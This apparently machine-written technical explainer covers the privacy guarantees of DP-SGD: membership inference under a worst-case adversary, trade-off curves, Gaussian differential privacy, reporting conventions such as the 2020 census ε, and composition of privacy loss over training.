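# Limits of DP-SGD under worst-case membership inference: why tight privacy accounting can still leave measurable leakage

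## What does DP-SGD promise, and against whom?

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, is a method of training machine learning models that limits how much they can reveal about any single training record. At every step of training, it caps each record's influence on the model and adds random noise. Most later work builds on the version in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), Meta distributes an implementation in its open-source Opacus library, and Google trained its language model VaultGemma with differential privacy, the formal standard that DP-SGD meets.

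DP-SGD limits membership inference, which means deciding, from whatever a training run releases, whether a given record was in the training data. Membership can be sensitive. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns the diagnosis. DP-SGD limits how well any attacker can infer membership, even one who knows nearly everything about the run, but it does not make inference impossible. The limit depends mainly on the noise added during training, and calculating the limit exactly does not lower it.

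### One update, step by step

Training adjusts a neural network's many parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures the network's errors on the data. The gradient of the loss on one record is a vector, with one entry per parameter, that points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent draws a batch of records, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Each such move is a round. An epoch is one pass over the data and consists of M rounds. Training usually runs for several epochs.

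DP-SGD changes what happens between computing the gradients and moving. In round j, with batch S_j and current parameters w_j, it first clips each record's gradient g to a fixed length C:

[g]_C = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

A gradient shorter than C passes through unchanged, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C. The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise, and divides by the batch size:

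G̃_j = (1/|S_j|) · ( Σ [g_i]_C + N(0, (Cσ)²I) )

Finally, DP-SGD updates the parameters to w_{j+1} = w_j − η·G̃_j, where η is the learning rate. The noise N(0, (Cσ)²I) is drawn independently for each parameter, with mean zero and standard deviation Cσ. The noise multiplier σ is the size of the noise relative to the clipping length C.

Noise of a fixed size can hide a record only if clipping limits how much that record contributes. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a noisy sum in which one record may take any value, all the others are zero, and the noise has standard deviation σ. If the record is either 2σ or −2σ, an attacker can tell which from the sign of the published sum about 98 per cent of the time, and a larger record would be identifiable almost always. DP-SGD therefore has to clip each record's gradient separately, whereas ordinary training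 that clips for stability can usually do so after averaging. It also has to compute every gradient in a batch at the same w_j. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) points out that if one record's gradient fed into the computation of the next, that record would move the sum by more than its own clipped length. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch, breaks the analysis in this way.

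Changing the clipping norm C alone does not change the privacy guarantee. Doubling C doubles both the largest possible contribution and the noise, so the ratio of noise to contribution stays at σ. C does affect accuracy, because a small value distorts the gradients and a large one adds more noise.

Abadi and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler approach of training normally and adding noise once to the finished parameters, because nobody has a useful, tight description of how a network's final parameters depend on one record. Without one, the noise would have to be sized for the worst case, which would ruin the model.

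### The guarantee

Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record; the literature calls them neighbouring. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring D and D′ and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness, which in DP-SGD means the noise and the random choice of batches. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the data, so the algorithm learns nothing. At ε = 1 the two probabilities may differ by up to a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 by up to a factor of almost 3,000. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report in their practical guide, *How to DP-fy ML*, that database queries typically use ε below 1, while deep learning usually relaxes this to values up to 10.

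The term δ allows for rare outputs that break the e^ε limit. The usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues explain why with a deliberately bad algorithm that, for each record present, emits a signal unique to that record with probability δ. This algorithm satisfies the definition but exposes about δn people outright. Gaussian noise does not fail this way, because a somewhat larger ε leaves a smaller share of outputs over the limit.

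The definition translates directly into a limit on membership inference. An attacker looks at the output and answers "used" or "not used". A false positive is the answer "used" for a record that was absent, and a false negative is the answer "not used" for a record that was present. Let O be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to answer "used". The inequality then reads

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · (false positive rate) + δ

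*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) builds its theory on this reading, with the attacker trying to establish whether a person called Alice is in the data. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1 per cent can detect Alice at most 2.7 per cent of the time, which is barely better than chance. With ε = 8 and the same false positive rate, the bound comes to about 30, which places no limit on the detection rate because a probability can't exceed 1. If Alice is equally likely to be in or out and δ is zero, the attacker's chance of being right is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 99.97 per cent at ε = 8. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) also uses this formula. The attacker's success against a particular algorithm may be well below these upper limits. The exact relation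 between the false positive and false negative rates is a trade-off curve, which a single pair of ε and δ bounds only with straight lines.

### What counts as a neighbour

"Differ in one record" has several meanings, and the privacy guarantee depends on which one an analysis uses. Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset has a record that the other lacks, so the sum of clipped gradients changes by at most C. Under substitution adjacency, the datasets have equal size and one record replaces another. The sum can then change by as much as 2C, when the old and new gradients point in opposite directions, so the same protection needs twice the noise.

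Add/remove adjacency matches the position of someone deciding whether to opt out of training, as *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) observes, but it is awkward to analyse because the two datasets have different sizes. Zero-out adjacency keeps the size fixed by replacing the record with a ghost record whose gradient is always zero, and the largest change stays at C. The ghost record exists only in the proof. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) uses zero-out adjacency because the batches then have the same distribution whether or not the real record is present, so the only difference is the record's own contribution.

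Papers also define the noise multiplier σ differently. Van Dijk and Nguyen add noise of standard deviation 2Cσ rather than Cσ because they assume batches of a fixed size, in which a new record always displaces an old one. Opacus includes each record in a batch independently at random, so a new record displaces nothing and the factor of 2 is not needed, provided that the attacker does not learn the batch's actual size. The same σ may therefore mean twice as much noise in one paper as in another.

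Add/remove adjacency protects the fact of membership, but it gives weaker protection to someone whose membership is already known and whose secret is a detail of the record, such as its label. An add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) implies only (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under substitution. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference appears in real models. The researchers fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier thousands of times on 500 images, using either a target record or a replacement chosen to push the model in the opposite direction, and then tried to tell which one had been used. When each batch included a large share of the data, the measured leakage exceeded the add/remove ε but stayed consistent with the ε calculated for substitution. In networks trained from scratch on shopping records, replacement records no longer raised leakage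 above the add/remove ε, but gradients inserted directly into training still did. Most software libraries report the add/remove ε by default.

A record may also contain only part of a person's data. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that if one user contributes up to 20 examples, a guarantee of ε = 2 for each example becomes ε = 40 for the user.

### What the worst-case adversary can compute

Ertan and van Dijk distinguish two attackers. Their practical adversary sees only the noisy averaged update G̃_j in each round. The worst-case adversary, against whom the formal guarantee must hold, also knows the batch size and the sum of the batch's clipped gradients, excluding the target's. This adversary has the target record and sees the model at every round, so it can compute the target's clipped gradient, v. Three things remain hidden from it: the noise, which batch contains the target's position,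 and whether a real record or a ghost occupies that position.

With this knowledge the adversary undoes the averaging and subtracts everybody else:

Z_j = |S_j| · G̃_j − (sum of the other clipped gradients)

If the ghost is in the data, Z_j is pure noise, N(0, (Cσ)²I), in every round. If the real record is there instead, Z_j is v plus noise in the round that uses the record, and pure noise in the others. The other records in the batch no longer help hide the target, however many there are.

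The noise may still look overwhelming. In a network with a million parameters the noise vector has a typical length of about 1,000·Cσ, while v is never longer than C. But Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, and the adversary knows which direction to look in. Projecting Z_j onto the direction of v leaves a single number, whose noise has standard deviation Cσ however many parameters the model has. The discarded components have the same distribution in both cases and carry no information about membership. For a record whose gradient reaches the full length C, dividing by Cσ turns the problem into telling apart

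N(0, 1) and N(1/σ, 1)

The first is the distribution when the ghost record is present, and the second is the distribution in the round that uses the real record. A shorter gradient produces a smaller shift, but the analysis assumes the maximum length because the guarantee has to cover every record.

For this adversary, a run of DP-SGD on a model of any size reduces to a list of numbers, one per round. In an epoch that uses each record exactly once, either all M numbers come from N(0, 1), or one of them, at an unknown position, is shifted up by 1/σ. An adversary who knew the position would compare that number with the midpoint 1/(2σ) and, given even odds of membership, would be right 60 per cent of the time at σ = 2, 69 per cent at σ = 1 and 84 per cent at σ = 0.5. Not knowing the position makes the task harder, and how much harder depends on how the algorithm draws its batches. Ertan and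 van Dijk add that the adversary's view may contain other clues besides the Z_j. Leaving those out can only understate the leakage, so their lower bound on it still holds.

### Why assume so much?

Few real attackers know everyone else's gradients. The assumptions have two different origins, and Nasr and colleagues separate them usefully.

Some of the attacker's powers are part of the definition. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including the pair the attacker happens to know. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore treats knowledge of both datasets as part of the definition rather than a strong extra assumption. Earlier definitions of privacy depended on the particular dataset and often failed when each record had many attributes. Abadi and colleagues also allow for an adversary who controls all the other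 training records, which is hard to rule out in practice when the data are crowdsourced. The definition also sets no limit on the attacker's computing power. Cryptographic security often relies on a calculation being too slow to carry out, but van Dijk and Nguyen explain that the protection here is purely statistical, so the leakage cannot be made negligible while the model still learns something useful.

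Other assumptions come from the method of proof. Most developers publish only the final model, but the standard analysis treats every intermediate model as public because it bounds the leakage of each round and then combines the rounds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) and Nasr and colleagues agree that researchers have had no other way to prove a guarantee for deep networks in general. The definition of differential privacy would allow a proof that relies on the intermediate models staying secret.

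A guarantee against this strong attacker also holds against weaker ones. A weaker attacker sees only part of what the strong one sees, or something computed from it, such as the final model. The strong attacker could ignore the extra information and run the weaker attacker's test, so the weaker attacker can never achieve better error rates. The same proof therefore covers attackers with partial knowledge, attackers who see only the model's answers and, as *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) notes, attackers who have poisoned the rest of the data. However, a high bound on the worst-case attacker's success does not show that an ordinary attacker can come close to it, and researchers disagree about how much weight the worst case deserves.

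### Tight bounds and large leakage

For a given training procedure and δ, there is a smallest ε for which the guarantee holds. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, call it the "true privacy" parameter. It is the worst case over all neighbouring datasets and all events an attacker might test for. A proof gives an upper bound on it, and a successful attack gives a lower bound. An upper bound is tight when some dataset, record and training task attains it, so that no better proof can lower it without further assumptions. Tightness describes only that worst case, so most records in an ordinary dataset may leak less.

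For a single noisy release, Dong and colleagues proved that comparing two shifted Gaussians gives a tight bound on the leakage, which is reached by any two datasets whose results before noise are as far apart as possible. For full training runs, Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker every capability that the analysis allows, including a dataset built for the attack, and the measured leakage matched the proved bound. Before that, improved proofs had kept producing smaller values of ε for the same algorithm, because earlier calculations had overstated the leakage, so a model trained years earlier could appear to become more private.

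An accountant is a program or formula that performs this calculation, taking σ, the sampling scheme and the number of rounds and returning the guarantee for the whole run. Replacing a loose accountant with an exact one stops it overstating how much the mechanism can leak, but does not change the actual leakage, which may be large. For example, the exact guarantee for one release with σ = 1/3 is the difficulty of telling N(0, 1) from N(3, 1). A threshold of 1.5 separates them with false positive and false negative rates of about 7 per cent each, a level of protection that Dong and colleagues call "basically non-private". No tighter analysis can give a stronger guarantee, because an attacker can achieve these error rates using that threshold.

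## What does a trade-off curve show that a single ε and δ do not?

The σ = 1/3 example used a threshold of 1.5, but an attacker who wants to avoid false alarms could answer "used" only above 3. That cuts the false positive rate from 7 per cent to 0.13 per cent, but the attacker misses the record half the time when it is present. Plotting the two error rates for every threshold gives the trade-off curve, which shows the lowest false negative rate f(a) that any test can reach at each false positive rate a. Dong and colleagues proposed stating privacy guarantees as whole curves. A single ε and δ describe only a small part of the curve, and when δ is tiny, as it usually is, that part concerns attackers who almost never answer "used".

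### From tests to curves

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem of statistics, gives the test with the lowest false negative rate for any given false positive rate. The attacker calculates how probable the output would be with the record in the data, divides that by how probable it would be without the record, and answers "used" whenever the ratio exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the attacker along the curve, from no false positives at the left end to always answering "used" at the right.

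When the task is to tell N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1), larger observations always have larger ratios, so the best tests simply cut at some value t. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The false positive rate is the chance that N(0, 1) exceeds t, so a = 1 − Φ(t). The false negative rate is the chance that N(μ, 1) falls below t, which is Φ(t − μ). Solving the first equation for t and substituting gives the Gaussian curve:

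G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ)

A trade-off curve never rises above the line 1 − a, because an attacker can always ignore the output and guess "used" with probability a. The closer the curve is to this line of random guessing, the stronger the privacy. The curve is also convex, because an attacker can choose randomly between two tests and so reach any point on the straight line between them.

An algorithm satisfies f-differential privacy (f-DP) if the attacker's best curve lies on or above f for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so f is a lower bound on the attacker's errors. If f is G_μ, the algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP), and detecting a record is at least as hard as distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) with one draw. For a single DP-SGD update that certainly includes the target, the smallest such μ is 1/σ. A full run has a more complicated curve, which privacy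 accountants compute numerically.

An (ε, δ) guarantee also corresponds to a curve, made of straight pieces:

f(a) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·a, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − a)}

The middle term is the inequality from the definition, with the true positive rate written as one minus the false negative rate. The last term is the same inequality with the two datasets swapped. The two lines cross where both error rates equal (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

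Most algorithms satisfy infinitely many such pairs, because a larger ε allows a smaller δ. Dong and colleagues proved that the full collection of pairs and the curve contain the same information. Each pair contributes two straight lines that touch the curve from below, and the curve is the upper edge of all of them. For the Gaussian curve the pairs are

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε·Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

Someone who reports one pair keeps two of these lines and throws away the rest.

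Curves also show when one algorithm is more private than another. A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s implies that if one curve lies on or below another everywhere, anyone who holds the first algorithm's output can randomly process it into something with the same distribution as the second's. Every attack on the second algorithm therefore works at least as well on the first. If the curves cross, which algorithm is more private depends on how many false positives the attacker will accept.

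### The middle of the curve and its corners

At a false positive rate of a, the vertical gap between the guessing line and the curve is 1 − a − f(a), the best test's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The largest such gap is the advantage. It equals the total variation distance between the two output distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If membership and non-membership are equally likely, the attacker's chance of being wrong is the average of its two error rates, so the best attack accuracy is one half plus half the advantage.

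For the Gaussian curve, the gap is largest at the midpoint threshold, μ/2, where both error rates are Φ(−μ/2). The advantage there is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, and the attack accuracy is Φ(μ/2), or 69 per cent at μ = 1.

Ertan and van Dijk measure the same gap with the separation κ, the largest straight-line distance from the curve to the guessing line. Because the guessing line falls at 45 degrees, κ equals the advantage divided by √2. κ is 0 for perfect privacy and approaches 1/√2, or about 0.71, as privacy disappears. If the curve is symmetric, the largest distance occurs where both error rates have the same value â, and κ = (1 − 2â)/√2. They use κ to prove how much noise one epoch of DP-SGD needs.

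Accuracy, advantage and separation all describe the middle of the curve, where the two error rates are similar, so they do not determine how often an attacker can be nearly certain. An algorithm that publishes its entire dataset with probability 0.1, and otherwise publishes nothing, has the curve 0.9 − a, a line parallel to the guessing line. The best attack accuracy is 55 per cent, the same as a Gaussian guarantee with μ = 0.25 allows. But the first algorithm reveals a member with certainty in one run out of ten, while under the Gaussian guarantee an attacker who accepts one false positive in 10,000 identifies a member at most three times in 10,000.

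These two algorithms also illustrate Ertan and van Dijk's warning that separation has no composition theorem, meaning that the separations of two releases do not determine their combined separation. The advantage against each algorithm is 10 per cent after one run, but after two runs it is 19 per cent against the leaky algorithm and 14 per cent against the Gaussian one.

At a small δ, ε describes the upper left corner of the curve, where false positives are rare and detection is confident. At μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula above gives an ε of about 4.4. This pair defines two lines that bound the curve from below. One touches it where the false positive rate is about one in two million and the true positive rate is about one in 20,000. By symmetry, the other touches it near the opposite corner, where the attacker flags almost every member and almost every non-member. Between the corners,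 both lines are far below the curve. If members and non-members are equally likely, the pair alone would allow an attacker to be right up to 98.8 per cent of the time, while the full curve shows that the maximum is 69 per cent.

The middle of the curve also corresponds to an (ε, δ) pair, with ε = 0. Setting ε to zero in the Gaussian formula gives δ = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, which is the advantage. Software that computes δ for a given ε can therefore compute the advantage directly.

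Information about the middle also places only a weak limit on ε. The curve of a valid pair must pass on or below the true curve at the point of equal errors, and from this Ertan and van Dijk obtain

ε ≥ ln((1 + κ√2 − 2δ)/(1 − κ√2))

On the Gaussian trade-off curve with μ = 1, the point where the attacker's two error rates are equal requires an ε of at least 0.81, while the low-false-positive corner requires 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Both values are correct for the same algorithm, but they describe different parts of its curve.

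### One classifier, described twice

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, a 2025 position paper by Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, examines how misleading a single ε and δ can be in practice. Its main example is an image classifier that De and colleagues trained in 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. Training took 2,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 9.4, and each step included each image with probability 0.33. The classifier reached 81.4 per cent accuracy with a guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

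Gomez and colleagues computed the whole curve for this run. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the curve caps the true positive rate at 61 per cent. Someone who knew only the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ would have to allow for a true positive rate of 99.95 per cent. (The 99.95 per cent corresponds to an ε of about 7.5, slightly under the 8 that De and colleagues reported.) A pair with an ε this large is consistent with an almost perfect attack, but the noise actually used in the run rules out such an attack.

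The paper also reports that the run's curve is almost exactly Gaussian, with μ = 1.57. It measures the fit by regret, which is the most that a reported guarantee understates the attacker's lowest achievable probability of error, over all prior odds of membership. Reporting μ gives a regret of 0.1 percentage points, while reporting ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives 21.7 points. Two other widely used summaries, both based on a measure of distance called Rényi divergence, do about as badly, at 20.8 and 21.8 points. A table in the same paper lists μ = 1.3 for a model with the same accuracy and ε, but 1.57 is the value that reproduces the 61 per cent.

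A second problem with pairs is that two values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. Researchers usually choose δ based on dataset size, so papers about different datasets tend to use different values. For Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ corresponds to μ = 1.26, while ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 1.31. The algorithm with the larger ε is therefore more private at every false positive rate between 0 and 1, because Gaussian curves with different μ meet only at the end points.

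Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting μ. An accountant computes the curve f, and the reported μ is the largest value of Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(f(a)) along it. This is the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never rises above f, so it is a valid guarantee even when the fit is poor. Earlier work derived μ for DP-SGD from an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of steps goes to infinity, so it could understate the leakage of real runs. The new procedure avoids this problem because it starts from the computed curve. If the regret is below 0.01, reporting μ overstates the advantage by at most two percentage points, and Gomez and colleagues regard μ as a practically complete description.

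The fit improves with more steps and more noise, while the sampling rate has no simple effect. The paper's rule of thumb is that regret is below 0.01 for DP-SGD with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps, assuming that each record enters each batch independently at random. Many runs fall outside that range, including those with σ well below 1, where Ertan and van Dijk place the minimum noise for one epoch. For such runs, μ is still a valid bound, but the regret needs checking.

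Outside DP-SGD, summarising a trade-off curve with a single Gaussian parameter μ can fail. Randomised response, an old survey technique in which each person gives a false answer with a fixed probability, has a curve made of two straight lines. The best Gaussian floor under that curve has a regret of 0.058 and greatly overstates the risk at low false positive rates. An algorithm whose only known guarantee is a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero may have no finite μ. For example, the algorithm that publishes everything one time in ten lets an attacker identify members with no false positives, which no Gaussian curve permits. In these cases, Gomez and colleagues advise publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the whole curve, alongside the customary ε.

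### How much attack success does a given μ permit?

Switching to μ doesn't settle how large a value is acceptable. Dong and colleagues judged this from plotted curves, and considered μ up to 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline, and μ = 6 almost no guarantee. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, tried to be more systematic. Guidelines already exist for "pure" differential privacy (δ = 0), so they looked for the μ that permits the same attack success as a given pure ε.

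The μ that matches a given ε depends on how one measures the attacker's success. One measure is the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, which pure differential privacy caps at e^ε. For ε = 2, matching this ratio gives μ = 0.88 at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but 0.47 at a rate of one in 100,000. A second measure is precision, the share of the attacker's accusations that are correct when members and non-members are equally common. It is compared at a fixed recall, the share of members that the attacker catches. For the same ε, precision gives μ = 0.67 at a recall of 1 per cent, falling to 0.43 at one in 100,000. The third measure is the conventional ε at a small δ, which gives μ = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

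From these tables, Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious conversion for general use and suggest ε/3 where rare events do not matter. The tables cover pure ε from 0.1 to 2, so the rule has less support at the larger values common in deep learning. No conversion can match the two guarantees at every false positive rate, because the ratio of true to false positives never exceeds e^ε under pure differential privacy but can grow without limit under a Gaussian guarantee as the false positive rate approaches zero.

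The most useful part of both papers may be the tables that convert μ to attack success. The values below come from Gomez and colleagues and from Kulynych and Honkela, with attack accuracy calculated as Φ(μ/2).

| μ | Attack accuracy | True positive rate at 1% false positives | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Precision at 1% recall | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.0% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 66.7% | 0.93 |
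| 0.5 | 59.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 80.9% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 9.2% | 1.8% | 95.8% | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 77.3% | 20.4% | 5.6% | 99.4% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 37.2% | 13.8% | 99.9% | 10 |

The row for μ = 1 shows why "borderline" is a fair description. An attacker who must decide about every record is right 69 per cent of the time. If the attacker accuses only in the clearest cases, catching one member in a hundred, about 96 per cent of the accusations are right. Whether that is acceptable depends on what membership reveals. If it reveals a diagnosis, the few people the attacker can identify with confidence may matter more than the attacker's average accuracy.

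The table applies to a single record. Dong and colleagues proved that a μ-GDP guarantee for single records becomes a kμ-GDP guarantee for groups of k records, so a person who contributes 20 records under μ = 0.1 is protected only at μ = 2. The maximum accuracy of an attack against that person rises from 52 to 84 per cent.

### The census and its ε of 19.61

A value of μ means little to readers who have learned to think in ε. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, propose to keep the familiar scale but change how a value gets onto it. First choose a false positive rate a. Then read from the original guarantee the highest true positive rate it permits there, g. The operationally equivalent ε is the pure ε that would permit exactly the same true positive rate at that point:

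ε_a = max{ln(g/a), ln((1 − a)/(1 − g))}

At μ = 1 and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the Gaussian trade-off curve limits the true positive rate to 25.95 per cent. That is 5.19 times the false positive rate, and the natural logarithm of this ratio is 1.65, whereas the conventional conversion of the same guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives ε = 4.4.

Their main example is the 2020 US Census. The Census Bureau added discrete Gaussian noise to the population counts it released for redrawing electoral districts. It announced an ε of 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and critics took the large ε as a sign of weak protection. Taken alone, this (ε, δ) pair does guarantee little protection. JASON, a scientific advisory group that reported to the Bureau, calculated that the pair permits a true positive rate of 99.9999997 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

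Part of the Bureau's ε of 19.61 comes from how it was added up. The Bureau had tracked its noise in another unit, zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose parameter adds up across releases. Terada and colleagues showed that 19.61 is the sum of two separately converted and rounded values, 17.14 for data on persons and 2.47 for data on housing. Adding in the original unit and converting once gives 17.44, which also appears in the Bureau's own budget document. But even a pair with ε = 17.44 permits nearly perfect attacks, because converting to a single pair with a tiny δ loses most of the information.

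The original guarantee is much stronger than it appears from either number. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it caps the true positive rate at 69.8 per cent, for an operationally equivalent ε of 4.25. At false positive rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the equivalent values are 2.94 and 3.18. Treating the noise as ordinary Gaussian noise lowers the cap at 1 per cent to 48.7 per cent and the three ε values to 3.89, 2.70 and 2.13. Nobody has proved that this approximation gives a valid bound for the noise the Bureau used, although simulations by Kifer and colleagues in 2022 agreed with it to two decimal places.

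These results show that 19.61 greatly overstated the risk, but not that the risk was small. An ε of 2.94 sounds moderate, but at a false positive rate of 5 per cent it permits a true positive rate of up to 94.7 per cent. Even the more favourable Gaussian approximation gives 74 per cent. The familiar ε scale makes guarantees easier to compare, but readers can easily overlook the attack success rate it allows.

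Terada and colleagues also found that μ can give a misleading comparison between different kinds of noise. They compared Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, at equal variance. The true curves cross, with Laplace noise protecting better at false positive rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent and Gaussian noise protecting better at 25 and 50 per cent. With δ set to zero for Laplace and 10⁻¹⁰ for Gaussian, ε is 1 for Laplace and 4.49 for Gaussian, so Laplace seems better at every false positive rate. But μ is 1.03 for Laplace and 0.71 for Gaussian, which makes Gaussian seem better at every rate. The operationally equivalent ε keeps the right order at each rate, because it changes only the scale. The problem with μ matters less for DP-SGD, which always uses Gaussian noise and often has a nearly Gaussian curve.

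The proposal has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The value varies with the chosen false positive rate, so a single number can mislead if that rate isn't stated. The paper suggests reporting a range, which for the census is 2.93 to 4.25 between false positive rates of 1 and 10 per cent. An operationally equivalent ε of 4.25 matches the curve at only one point, so it does not mean that the algorithm satisfies differential privacy with ε = 4.25. Adding up the leakage of several releases still requires the original guarantee. The number is only as tight as the bound used to compute it, and in the census case it leaves out the totals that the Bureau published without noise, such as each state's population.

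### From membership to other attacks

Many people worry less about membership than about what an attacker could learn from a record already known to be in the data. The trade-off curve limits this too. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* considers an adversary who knows every other record and has some idea of what the target's record might contain. It may try to find a description that fits the target but nobody else in the data, to guess a hidden attribute such as a disease, or to reconstruct the record closely enough to pass some test. Let b be the attacker's baseline, the best success rate it could achieve without seeing the algorithm's output. For all three attacks, the paper proves that

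success rate ≤ 1 − f(b)

The right-hand side is the highest true positive rate that membership inference can reach at a false positive rate of b. The proof starts with a run that excludes the target's record. The output of that run carries no information about the record, so the attacker succeeds at most a fraction b of the time. Including the record can raise the probability of any event only up to the limit set by the curve. The last step averages over the records the target might have, which is valid because the curve bends in only one direction.

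At μ = 1, an attacker with a baseline success rate of one in 10,000 can succeed at most 0.33 per cent of the time, which is 33 times the baseline but still rare. An attacker guessing a secret with two equally likely values starts at 50 per cent and can reach at most 84 per cent. For any baseline, the gain is at most the advantage, which is 38 percentage points at μ = 1.

The 84 per cent is higher than the 69 per cent success rate of an attacker who tries to infer membership at μ = 1, but both figures are attainable in a noisy sum with σ = 1. If the target contributes 1 when present and nothing when absent, the attacker has to separate N(1, 1) from N(0, 1). If the attacker already knows that the target is present, and the secret determines whether the contribution is 1 or −1, the two means are twice as far apart. Guessing the sign then succeeds with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent. The paper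 only conjectures that its bound holds with equality in some non-trivial case, and this sum is one. The difference between the 69 and 84 per cent reflects the gap between add/remove and substitution adjacency, which Pradhan and colleagues measured in trained models.

The new bound is considerably tighter than older ones. For the state-level data of the 2020 census, with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the limit on how much an attacker can improve on its baseline is more than 99 percentage points under a standard analysis, 73 under an analysis based on Rényi divergence, and 52 under the new bound. GPT-2, a small language model, was also fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, with the requirement that no attack improve on its baseline by more than 15 points. Under the Rényi analysis, meeting that cap took so much noise that the model's accuracy was 52 per cent. The new bound met the same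 cap with about 20 per cent less noise, and accuracy rose to 70 per cent. Accuracy rose because the older analysis had kept actual leakage well below the cap, while the new bound allows leakage closer to it.

The bound is not the tightest possible for every attack, because a stricter one can be proved when the attacker guesses a two-valued attribute and one value is more common than the other. The definition of re-identification is also narrow, since singling out a record is necessary but not sufficient for naming the person.

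The choice of baseline is a greater practical concern. An organisation could make its release look safe by assuming an attacker with very little background knowledge, which would make the calculated risk small. The paper recommends justifying the baseline openly, or using the advantage, which covers all baselines at once. The bound also applies only to what the guarantee counts as one record, which may be a single document for a language model trained on web pages.

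## How is privacy loss added up over training, and what does exact accounting leave unchanged?

A single noisy update has a simple trade-off curve, but a training run releases many updates, typically between 1,000 and 300,000 according to Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*. Composition combines the guarantees for the separate updates into one guarantee for all of them.

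Privacy accountants track the privacy loss because it adds up over updates, while an attacker's advantage does not. In a run of 100 updates with σ = 10, each computed on the full dataset, every update includes the target. From one update, the attacker must distinguish N(0, 1) from N(0.1, 1), which gives an advantage of 4 percentage points. Adding this up over 100 updates would give an impossible 400 points. The actual advantage over the whole run is 38 points.

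### The privacy loss

Let P be the distribution of the output without the target's record, and Q the distribution with it. The privacy loss of an output o is

L(o) = ln(Q(o)/P(o))

This is the logarithm of the ratio that the Neyman–Pearson test compares with its threshold. A loss of 0 means that the output is equally likely either way, a loss of 2 means that it is 7.4 times as likely with the record, and a negative loss points to the record's absence. Because the output is random, so is the loss. Its distribution when the record is present determines δ for every ε:

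δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L))]

Only outputs with a loss above ε contribute, and each contributes only the part of its probability that breaks the e^ε limit.

The noise in each step is independent, so the probability of a whole sequence of outputs is a product of one factor per step. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the privacy loss of a run is the sum of the losses of its steps. This also holds for adaptive composition, in which later steps depend on earlier outputs, because each factor is then a conditional probability given everything released so far. DP-SGD is adaptive because it computes each gradient at a model that earlier noise has already changed.

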